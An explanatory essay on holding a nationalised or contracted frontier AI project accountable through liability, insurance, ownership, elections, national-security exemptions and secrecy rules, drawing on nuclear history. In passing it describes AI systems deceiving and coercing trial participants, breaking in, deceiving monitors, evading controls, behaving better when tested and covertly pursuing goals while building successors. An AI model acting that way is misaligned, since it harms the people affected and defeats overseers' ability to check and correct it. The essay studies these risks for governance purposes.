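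He would address the judgment-proof problem by making developers pay for near misses. Nobody will collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts, so he would have courts award them earlier, after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, that gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

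The developer can pay $2 billion, so the threat is credible. But an award of that size covers the full risk only if the accident and the lawsuit are sure to happen. If only one such deployment in ten led to a lawsuit, the award would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect. Weil acknowledges that his scheme works badly if there are few warnings before an AI catastrophe, or if the precautions that prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones. American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. They are also reluctant to award many times the actual harm, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the harm.

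Liability law also can't hold a company responsible for making the race itself more dangerous. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, OpenAI hurries in response, and OpenAI's next system causes harm. No court would make Meta pay for that harm. Weil also concedes that private lawsuits start to fail if the state nationalises AI, although he adds that most regulation would too.

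In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, the article Weil was answering, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue that regulation should come first and lawsuits should fill the gaps. They doubt that damages can deter harms larger than a company's total value, and expect victims to struggle to prove which AI system hurt them. Cases can take years or decades, and most settle before a court decides them. But they also think courts have some advantages over a regulator. Courts can judge each case on its facts instead of waiting for an agency to update its rules, and companies may find it harder to influence courts in many states than a single agency.

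The most serious objection to using liability to keep developers careful is that it discourages them from investigating and disclosing dangers that society relies heavily on them to discover. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls liability "actively perverse" in some respects for this reason. If the law had imposed billions in damages for near misses, Anthropic's lawyers might have advised against searching the logs that revealed its models' break-ins. Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or neutral experts to have the power to investigate the risks too.

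Removing liability, as nationalisation largely would, might not bring more openness, because an agency can fear public alarm as much as a company fears a lawsuit. The US Atomic Energy Commission avoided testing milk for radioactive fallout, although the courts later found that it owed the victims nothing.

Compulsory insurance has a similar weakness. Shavell shows that it makes firms more careful if insurers can observe their precautions and charge accordingly. If insurers can't, it may make firms less careful, because their own assets are no longer at risk. In his example, a power company with $200 million must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant, and may then skip extra inspections and training that don't affect its premium. The later *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) reaches the same conclusion and adds that such requirements can keep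 out firms that ought to be allowed to operate. An insurer can count a nuclear plant's safety valves, but it would struggle to judge precautions against a misaligned AI when, as Weil himself says, nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. No insurer could pay a $10 trillion claim either.

Extending liability to a company's owners would put more money at risk. Shavell says this reduces danger to the extent that the owners can control the company. Amazon and Alphabet could pay far larger damages than Anthropic alone, but their Anthropic shares carry no votes. Shavell also discusses criminal penalties and direct safety rules. Criminal penalties can deter people who would not be deterred by losing their assets. Safety rules can force a firm to take precautions, but they do not make it pay for the harm that remains, so too many firms may still enter a dangerous business.

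So far, the lawsuits have been about much smaller harms. Ramakrishnan describes the first major batch of American tort suits over general-purpose models, including *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, both filed in 2025, and two cases against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. In one of these two, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida let most of the claims go ahead in 2025. Legislatures have also begun to consider and pass laws on developers' liability, mostly aimed at harms such as suicides allegedly caused by chatbots. These cases give companies a reason to protect vulnerable users, but they do not establish whether a court would award damages for a danger that never materialised, as Weil's plan requires.

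In late 2025, several American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Under Weil's scheme, developers would have to carry insurance, so insurers could keep a dangerous model off the market by refusing to cover it. Without that requirement, the developer can release the model anyway, and any victims can claim only against the developer's own assets.

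### Customers, investors and staff

A careless company can also lose money without going to court, if its customers leave or its investors sell. These pressures work best on failures that customers notice. A business will change suppliers if its coding assistant keeps deleting files, but it has little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon, and it can't easily tell which model that is.

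Going public exposes a company to more of this pressure. Bostrom lists disclosure rules, whistleblower protections, activist investors and a greater risk of lawsuits among the reasons some leading AI companies had stayed private. Anthropic accepted all four when it went public.

How much risk investors want an AI company to take depends on what else they own. Someone who owns shares only in that company gains if its gambles succeed and can lose no more than they invested if the gambles fail. A fund that owns part of every large company would lose on nearly all of its holdings in a catastrophe, so it has a financial reason to prefer caution. Three managers of such funds, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together control about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies, according to a study Bostrom cites. But they have much less influence at Alphabet and Meta, where insiders hold controlling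 stakes.

Staff may have more influence than customers or investors because they understand the systems and are hard to replace. A researcher who thinks their company is reckless can join another, but if a single state project employed everyone working on frontier models, resigning would mean leaving the field.

### Bostrom's case for shareholder-owned developers

Bostrom thinks the race between states could be less dangerous if people and governments around the world could buy shares in the one or more companies building AGI. Under this "open global investment" model, the host government would set safety rules and could ban an unsafe product or halt development, but it would promise not to seize a company or impose special punitive taxes on it.

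He offers three arguments that bear on safety. Rival states and their elites would have less reason to race against or sabotage a company they partly owned. The company and the government would each have significant power, whereas a national project might answer only to the government. And the arrangement relies on property and company law that courts have long tested, rather than on a new institution.

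Going by the race models, the first effect would be modest. Bostrom mentions 20% as a possible limit on any one country's holding. If China owned that much and therefore came to value a safe American success a fifth as much as its own, its enmity would fall from 1 to 0.8, and an American company with a lead of 0.1 could raise its safety from 0.1 to 0.125. Even this estimate is generous, because dividends would do little to reassure a state that fears military domination, and the US government might seize China's shares. Bostrom says that current investment opportunities are certainly not enough to make rivals give up their own projects.

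He suggests making seizure harder by placing data centres abroad, or by giving several foreign countries digital keys that would let enough of them, acting together, shut down the company's computers. He intends the keys to protect investors, but they would also let some foreign governments stop a project that endangered their people.

Bostrom's model gives foreigners more influence than a national project would. An American state project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership, although those people could suffer from its mistakes. But shareholders vote in proportion to their wealth, and the richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth. Bostrom replies that poor countries would have even less influence under the realistic alternatives, and that governments or charities could buy shares on their citizens' behalf.

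Wider ownership does not solve the judgment-proof problem, because a company with a million shareholders can still pay out only what it owns. It is also in tension with Weil's plan, because foreign investors who had relied on a promise against confiscation might object to a multibillion-dollar penalty for an accident that did not happen. The government would have to convince them that safety penalties were not a way of gradually confiscating the company.

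### When voters can do the same work

Officials risk their jobs more than their own money, so a state project depends on voters and legislators to punish carelessness. Voters and legislators had some formal control over the Nevada nuclear tests. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to protect public health and to get the president's consent to the tests at least once a year. But Congress did not specify the precautions, and the AEC ran both the tests and the programme that informed residents about them. Cancers from radiation can take years to appear, and by then the people responsible may have left office. The people living downwind were also a small part of the national electorate.

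Voters had even less control over the Manhattan Project. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that Harry Truman did not know about it while he was vice president. Voters can't punish a government for taking a risk that it keeps secret from them.

Elections hold governments to account better when harm is visible, comes soon and falls on people who can vote. An AI accident that cut off electricity across several American states would probably meet these conditions. A near miss inside a secret laboratory would not, nor would an accident whose victims were mostly abroad. Even when voters want more caution, a president's veto can block a bill that would require it.

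Voters can also punish an official only so much. A president can lose office only once, whether an accident kills a hundred people or a million, so officials can be judgment proof in a sense. If they expect voters to remove them for losing the race too, they have no more career reason to avoid a disaster than to avoid coming second, like a company that faces bankruptcy either way. They may also believe that racing is their duty to the country.

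## Which safety laws stop at national security?

Lawsuits and elections punish carelessness only after it causes harm, if at all. A safety law can apply earlier by requiring developers to test models and report accidents, and it can bind a government that victims have no right to sue. But legislators in Europe and the United States have written national-security exemptions for military, intelligence or defence activity into most AI rules. The exemptions vary in scope, and some leave a private contractor with duties that a government agency doing the same work would not have.

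### What the European exemptions remove

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both AI systems, such as a program that screens job applications, and the general-purpose models inside them. Article 2(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to private arms companies as well as armies. A system that a company offers to both soldiers and hospitals stays under the Act because its purpose is not exclusively military.

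The exemption mentions systems but not models. Under Article 2(1), reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 2*, the Act also applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the market. Its main duties for frontier developers concern those models. Developers of the most capable ones must test them against attack, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Read literally, the Act would impose these duties on a company that sold such a model to a defence ministry without building it into a system. The ministry's lawyers could reply that the same article leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, and a court might agree.

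The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that a separate exemption covers research, development and prototyping before a system or model reaches the market. A ministry that trained a model and kept it in the laboratory could therefore stay outside the Act even without the military exemption, and a company could do the same until it began to sell its model.

The Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*) justifies the exemption on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law already governs military activity. International law requires many states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful to use, but such a review would not normally consider whether the developers might lose control of a model during training.

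A post on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, argues that the exemption conflicts with the EU's own case law and that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law still applied when a state made telecoms companies hand data to its intelligence services. By analogy, the exemption might protect a ministry's suppliers less than the ministry itself.

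The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted an AI treaty with three exemptions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes the one for national security as a blanket exemption. Under Article 3, a state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, though it must still respect international law, including human rights. The treaty also entirely excludes national defence, along with most research on systems not yet available for use. These exemptions do little to weaken protection against catastrophe, because the treaty deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and has no detailed testing rules for frontier models.

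### What American agencies follow instead

No US federal statute requires frontier developers to test their models. The main federal safety rules cover government agencies that use AI. Under M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a civilian agency must test AI before relying on it for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and must monitor it afterwards. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence systems, weapons, military command systems and systems that handle classified information. A later OMB memorandum on political neutrality in chatbots also excludes national security systems but encourages agencies to apply its rules to them where practicable, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

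In October 2024, President Biden gave the security agencies separate rules in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. An accompanying framework banned some uses, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required agencies to assess and test other high-risk uses.

President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026 in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave officials until 3 September to issue a new policy, which should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". He also ordered a classified annex. No replacement policy was publicly known by the end of November, so outsiders could not tell which tests the security agencies had to run.

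Trump was stricter about cybersecurity. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* requires cybersecurity rules for national security systems to be "equivalent to or exceed" those for other federal systems. He could have set a similar minimum for AI safety.

Observers disagree about NSPM-11. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accuses the administration of paying lip service to rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order issued days earlier as a turn towards caution. Both views have some support. Trump asked for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and for standard test methods, but nobody outside the government can enforce the memorandum in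 court.

The Pentagon also set out its own principles for responsible AI in a 2021 memo. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its 10 authorised posts. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the GAO's Alissa Czyz pointed to the more basic weakness that the principles are in a memo rather than a binding instruction.

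The Pentagon does issue binding instructions when it wants to. Since September 2026, its developers have needed human review and approval for any AI-generated change to safety-critical code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

Extending the civilian rules to a national AI project would not be enough to make it safe. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, but a frontier project could lose control of a model during training or internal tests, before any agency used it.

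### Would state laws bind a federal project?

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws with similar definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the four main duties in California's law: certain developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, unlike California and New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

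None of these Illinois requirements would apply to a federal agency that trained its own model. The engrossed bill, an earlier version than the one the governor signed, covers a "person" who trains a frontier model and defines "person" as an individual, company or other nongovernmental body (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The US Constitution also bars states from regulating federal agencies without Congress's consent.

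A contractor is a person under the bill, so the law would still bind it. The bill mainly covers "catastrophic risk", roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from one incident. But it leaves a large gap by excluding risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A California State Assembly analysis lists the same exclusion in SB 53. It is unclear whether a company's training run under a federal contract counts as the company's activity or the government's. If it is the company's, the contractor must assess the danger that the model escapes during training, but most of the duty to assess catastrophic risk disappears if it is the government's.

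Developers would still have to report some incidents either way. The Illinois bill requires a developer to report a loss of control or a theft of the model that leads to death or injury, whether or not the risk counts as catastrophic. But a developer must report a model that deceives its monitors only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A contractor whose military model evaded its controls without hurting anyone could therefore argue that it had nothing to report. The contractor could also argue that a model the government owned was not one of "its" models.

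New York's definitions are close to those of Illinois, so a contractor there would probably be in a similar position.

### One model, two customers

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ computing operations. This exceeds both the Illinois threshold of 10²⁶ and the threshold of 10²⁵ above which the EU presumes that a model poses large-scale risks. In the first case, the company sells the model to the public. In the second, it trains the same model solely for a defence ministry, meaning the Pentagon for American law and a member state's ministry for EU law.

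| Duty | For public sale | For the ministry only |
|---|---|---|
| EU: test the model and reduce its risks | Yes | Arguable for a bare model, doubtful for one inside a military system |
| EU: report serious incidents | Yes | Same uncertainty |
| EU: independent audit | No yearly audit, but the Commission can evaluate the model | Same uncertainty about the Commission's powers |
| US federal law: test, report or submit to audit | No general duty | Only what the contract and Pentagon rules require |
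| US states: assess catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, except for risks from lawful federal activity |
| US states: report incidents | Yes, within 72 hours in Illinois | Yes for some deaths and injuries, doubtful for near misses |
| US states: independent audit | Illinois only, from 2028 | Illinois only, but with less to examine |

Federal secrecy law would also limit the Illinois audit. The bill gives the auditor access to unredacted safety documents, but an auditor without clearance could not legally see classified ones. The company could cut material from its public reports on national-security grounds, though it would have to describe and justify the cuts as far as secrecy allowed.

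Even the civilian duties have limited force. The highest Illinois penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Those fines are tiny for a company that spends billions on computing, although it might care about the publicity.

The company would also have less power to withdraw the ministry's model. If it found a dangerous flaw in the public version, it could shut off access the same day. Under NSPM-11, the security agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without federal approval. This protects soldiers from being cut off by a supplier during a war, but the company could no longer stop the model on its own. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and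 Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects such policies to become contract terms and notes that agencies must drop companies whose "pattern of conduct" is inconsistent with the policies.

In practice, the Pentagon and civilian customers often use the same model. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to deploy AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. When the Pentagon adapts a commercial model, it benefits from any tests that civilian law required before public release. A state project that trained its own models would lose that benefit, so the exemptions would matter much more under nationalisation than they do now.

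### How environmental law reached the weapons plants

The agencies that ran American nuclear weapons plants once claimed a similar exemption from environmental law. From 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission both ran the plants and regulated them, and its successors, including the Department of Energy, kept that arrangement. In the 1970s Congress told federal facilities to obey new pollution laws, but the agencies read them narrowly. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that federal facilities in Kentucky did not need state air-pollution permits, because Congress had not clearly given up their immunity.

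The Department of Energy argued that the Atomic Energy Act also exempted its plants from the 1976 law on hazardous waste, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act. In *LEAF v. Hodel* (1984), environmental groups challenged this claim over the Y-12 weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. A federal district court held that the plant was subject to the waste law and also needed a permit for its discharges into water, which meant that outsiders could now hold the department to rules it had not written.

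States could not fine a federal agency for past violations of pollution laws. Ohio sued over pollution at the Fernald uranium plant and sought such fines. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress had allowed fines to force an agency to obey a court order, but not to punish past violations. An agency could therefore break the law until a court ordered it to stop, and pay no fine for what it did before the order.

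Congress reversed that result for hazardous waste less than six months later. The Federal Facility Compliance Act (1992) let states fine federal agencies for past violations and let the Environmental Protection Agency issue orders against them. Federal agents had already raided the Rocky Flats plutonium plant in Colorado to investigate environmental crimes. The original waste law's penalties did not fully apply to the government until 16 years after the law passed.

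The reform did not change the Court's ruling on water pollution, and it left the Department of Energy in charge of radioactive material regulated under the Atomic Energy Act. Taxpayers pay the fines, just as they pay damages.

The waste law has a national-security exemption, but the president must grant it for a particular facility and renew it if it is to last more than a year. President Clinton used this power in 1995 for the secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, where former workers had sued over the burning of toxic waste. He exempted the site only from rules that would have required disclosing classified information. The AI Act's exemption, by contrast, applies automatically, without anyone having to justify it case by case.

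### The case for exempting the state

Supporters of exemptions argue that safety reports can help an enemy. A description of how a military model fails also shows how to attack it, and even a list of the tests may reveal what the model is for. Supporters also argue that exemptions prevent delays. In NSPM-11, Trump blames earlier administrations' "undue bureaucracy" for slowing adoption while rivals went ahead. In a war, a delay that a civilian regulator considers prudent could lead to deaths.

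The third reason is command responsibility. A commander is responsible for what their forces do, but a regulator or supplier who can block a weapon doesn't share that responsibility. NSPM-11 keeps commanders and agency heads accountable at every level.

Secrecy is a poor reason not to write a report, since cleared inspectors could read one that is rightly kept from the public. Illinois already lets companies redact the documents they publish while keeping the originals. The Groom Lake exemption shows that a government can protect secrets without dropping the underlying safety rule.

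Speed is a stronger reason to exempt a weapon needed in battle than a training run that lasts months. A law could let officials waive a test in an emergency and require them to record why. But a state that believes it is racing for its survival may treat the whole programme as an emergency, so waivers would need time limits and an independent check to keep them rare.

Command responsibility works best when the commander understands the danger. An officer can judge whether to fire a missile, but may be unable to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do, even when held responsible for the result.

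### When companies invoke national security

Private developers can use the same arguments to ask for fewer rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must dismantle safety oversight to win the AI race. He quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and finds similar language at Google and among officials. If every country reasons this way, each removes its safeguards because it expects the others to, and all end up less safe.

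Abiri says the belief depends on three assumptions. The first is that a lead will last, but he cites a fall in the gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The second is that rules slow innovation substantially, but he argues that clear rules can attract investment and reduce uncertainty. The third is that going faster makes a country safer overall, but he argues that deregulation spreads tools for propaganda and biological weapons, and eventually leads countries to deploy systems they cannot control.

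His evidence on the first assumption is the weakest. The 9% and 2% come from users' votes on publicly available chatbots, so they don't cover unreleased or military models. Someone who expects a decisive strategic advantage could also accept that leads are short and still want to race, because even a few months might be enough to lock in victory. Abiri's third argument, that being first is worth little if the winner can't control what it has built, is a better reply to that person.

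Companies have had mixed success with the national-security argument. Supporters of a proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws warned of losing to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). EPIC's president, Alan Butler, replied that a president cannot abolish state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

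The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep stronger laws. Companies that want to escape state laws still have to persuade Congress or a court, while Trump removed the security agencies' AI rules with a single memorandum.

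## Does classification make a dangerous project safer or less safe?

A law can require a project to report its accidents, but if the reports are classified, only people with permission can read them. The engineer who most needs a report may work at another site and lack that permission.

Secrecy can prevent accidents by making models harder to steal. As Aschenbrenner points out, a thief who copies a frontier model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, doesn't have to keep its developer's precautions. Secrecy may also protect the developer's lead. But it can shut out independent reviewers, stop staff from warning anyone and leave the public unaware of a risk it might have objected to.

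### How secrecy rules hide hazards

Under President Obama's 2009 order on classification, American officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much a leak would damage national security. To read it, a person must have a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They must also need the information for their work, as judged by whoever holds it. A project can also be compartmentalised, so that each group is told only about its own part.

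Clearance rules keep information from most outside experts and from the people who live near a plant. The need-to-know rule protects people only if whoever holds the information realises that someone else is in danger. Compartmentalisation can separate two facts that look harmless until someone puts them together. In an AI project, one group might know that a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, while another group relies on test results to decide whether to connect the model to the internet.

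Obama's order forbids officials from classifying information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. Outsiders can't easily check whether officials comply, because they can't see the classified information.

Secrecy about progress might calm a race, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, or speed it up, as in the missile race of the 1950s. But a project could often share information about hazards, such as how an accident happened, without revealing how far ahead it is.

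### What Oak Ridge's workers did not know

During the Second World War, plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the form of uranium that the atomic bomb needed. If too much of it collects in one place, a chain reaction starts and releases radiation that can kill people nearby. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that most workers there had no idea what they were making. The Army wanted to keep all knowledge of the bomb at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that was designing it.

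The physicist Emilio Segrè discovered the danger while visiting Oak Ridge about a different problem. The plant kept getting its uranium-235 measurements wrong, and he had insisted on going there to help, despite the Army's objections. He saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution around the plant and learned that they planned to handle purified uranium the same way.

Army officials knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant was safe because it would never hold that much. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far more effective at sustaining a chain reaction. In a solution, a tenth or even a hundredth as much uranium could be enough to start one. Los Alamos physicists knew this but had not seen how Oak Ridge handled its solutions. As Feynman told it, the Army's first response was to complain that Segrè had upset the workers by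 telling them.

Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, had two groups calculate how much material could safely be stored together, and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with the results. Segrè had noticed large batches of boxes in one room, and Feynman found more on the other side of the wall. The simple remedies were to keep the boxes apart and to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions.

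A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them. As Oppenheimer had told him to, he added that Los Alamos would accept no responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were given the explanation. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge's engineers then started making their own calculations and redesigning the plant.

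Feynman recalled this later and enjoyed a good story, so the dialogue may not be exact. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History confirms that he helped the engineers work out safe storage, and the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Richard P Feynman* also reports that he worked on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge.

His briefing did not end the danger. In 1958 a chain reaction started in a drum of uranium solution at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant. An engineer says in the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Remembering the 1958 Nuclear Criticality Accident* that the plant learned from it to keep large containers away from such solutions. A similar hazard had alarmed Segrè more than a decade earlier.

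Keeping workers uninformed also slowed the work. Feynman's computing group at Los Alamos solved three problems in nine months before he got permission to tell its members what their numbers meant, and nine problems in three months afterwards. He credited the explanation for the speedup, though the group had also begun running several problems at once.

Secrecy did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, from passing bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Compartmentalisation limits what one spy can learn. The workers handling the uranium knew very little, but Fuchs worked where people knew most about the bomb.

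### What Chernobyl's operators did not know

The Soviet RBMK reactor generated civilian electricity, but the secretive Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which made nuclear weapons, oversaw its design. That ministry also ran the first RBMK plant, near Leningrad. The Ministry of Power ran others, including Chernobyl.

In an RBMK reactor, the chain reaction can speed up when cooling water turns to steam, and the extra heat then makes more steam. Operators slow the reaction by lowering control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core. On 30 November 1975, the Leningrad operators raised almost all the rods as they hurried to restart a reactor after mistakenly disconnecting a turbine. Part of the core overheated, a fuel channel burst and radioactive material escaped, but nobody warned the local population.

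*The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) describes how the weapons ministry refused to let Ministry of Power officials take part in the investigation or read its findings, although they were preparing to run the same type of reactor. The weapons ministry had already concealed a 1957 explosion at its Mayak plutonium plant. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, went to the control room the day after the accident, but staff would not let him read the shift log because the plant's director had forbidden them to share it. The paper relies mostly on memoirs, and the investigators' conclusions are still unpublished.

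The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the fuel channel. In a 1991 report, a Soviet commission found this explanation unconvincing because the ministry's own experts had called for a faster emergency shutdown system in 1976. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, reprinted the report in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). Chernobyl still had no such system ten years after the experts called for it.

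One lesson from the Leningrad accident reached Chernobyl as a rule, without the full reason for it. New regulations required operators to shut the reactor down if its operating reactivity margin fell below 15 rods, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. The margin is roughly the number of control rods' worth of absorption left in the core. Chernobyl's staff thought the limit was meant to help them keep the power even across the core. They did not know that a low margin also made the steam effect stronger. On 26 April 1986, they let the margin fall below the limit during a test, and the reactor exploded.

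Feynman had warned Oak Ridge against relying on unexplained rules, but understanding this rule might not have been enough for Chernobyl's operators to prevent the accident. The IAEA thinks the operator probably didn't know the margin during the critical part of the test. The computer that calculated it took 10 to 15 minutes to do so and was about 50 metres from the controls.

Secrecy explains less about a second flaw. The control rods had graphite sections beneath them, so when a fully raised rod began to descend, it briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. An emergency shutdown could therefore make an accident worse. Engineers discovered this in late 1983 while starting up two reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. The chief designer told every RBMK plant about the problem and promised to correct it, but he did not, and the plants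 never adopted the temporary limits he recommended. Many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

After the accident, Soviet experts concealed the flaw from foreign reviewers. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, they blamed the operators, and the IAEA's advisers found their account plausible. Some outside analysts then struggled to make the steam effect alone fit the published timing, so they looked for another cause and proposed the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987. The outsiders had used only data released by the Soviet Union to find a flaw that its own engineers had known about and left in place.

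The IAEA blames the disaster on poor communication, weak regulation, pressure to produce electricity and a general neglect of safety, and doesn't single out classification as a cause. The Soviet Union also failed to act on the lessons of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in the United States, which were public. Secrecy kept the Leningrad findings from people who needed them, but those people might have ignored them anyway.

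### What companies keep to themselves

A company can protect information as a trade secret if keeping it from competitors makes it valuable and the company takes reasonable steps to hide it. The company can also choose to disclose the information. A judge can order a company to hand over its records, under seal if necessary, but the US government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a lawsuit altogether.

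Companies also use contracts to silence people. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and the possible loss of shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. A government agency that silenced its staff through classification would be harder to expose, because the reporter's sources could go to prison.

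Companies can keep only so much secret because they need to sell products, and customers and outside researchers can test whatever they release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect this limit to weaken as companies reserve more of their best models for internal use. A company whose model can do its researchers' work may use it to build a better one, pull further ahead and prefer not to show rivals what it has.

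Stix and colleagues worry most about a model that covertly pursues its own goals while helping to develop its successor. They also fear that a company could gain enough power this way to disrupt democracy before anyone outside noticed. They concede there is no public evidence on how carefully companies check the models they use internally. They examined more than 20 laws and bills in the United States and the European Union and concluded that "deploy" could cover internal use in most of them. California's frontier AI law explicitly includes internal use in the risk assessments that large developers must send to the state.

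A state project could go further than any company, since it would not need customers and might never release a model. Stix and colleagues say many of their concerns would remain if governments took over the companies.

### Who may warn outsiders

California's law protects company employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority even if the company has broken no law, and they can sue if it punishes them for doing so. Federal law also lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of the law. An employee who goes to a newspaper has much less protection, but usually risks being sued and losing their career rather than going to prison.

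A federal employee with a security clearance may take a warning to an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing within an agency, or to certain committees of Congress. Both can hear classified details and may have more power to act than a newspaper. But giving those details to a newspaper can be a crime under the Espionage Act, punishable by up to 10 years in prison for each offence, and American courts have not accepted the defence that the public needed to know.

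Cleared employees can also lose their clearance, and with it any chance of classified work. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. Congress has since banned agencies from revoking clearances to punish whistleblowers, but appeals mostly stay within the executive branch. Inspectors general are also part of that branch, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

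A company's employees might lose some whistleblower protection when the company works for the government. California's law does not count risks from lawful federal activity, so a contractor's engineer who warned that a federal model was dangerous might have to rely on the separate federal law for defence contractors' staff. That law protects reports to officials and Congress but does not cover work for the intelligence agencies.

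### Can a secret project have independent checks?

One remedy is to give inspectors security clearances to look for hazards. Feynman did this job at Oak Ridge. He could see the whole plant, he knew physics that its staff didn't, and he found a danger that Segrè had missed. He also worked for a different laboratory and could use Oppenheimer's threat. But both sites belonged to the same Army project, and the colonel could have refused to let him explain the danger.

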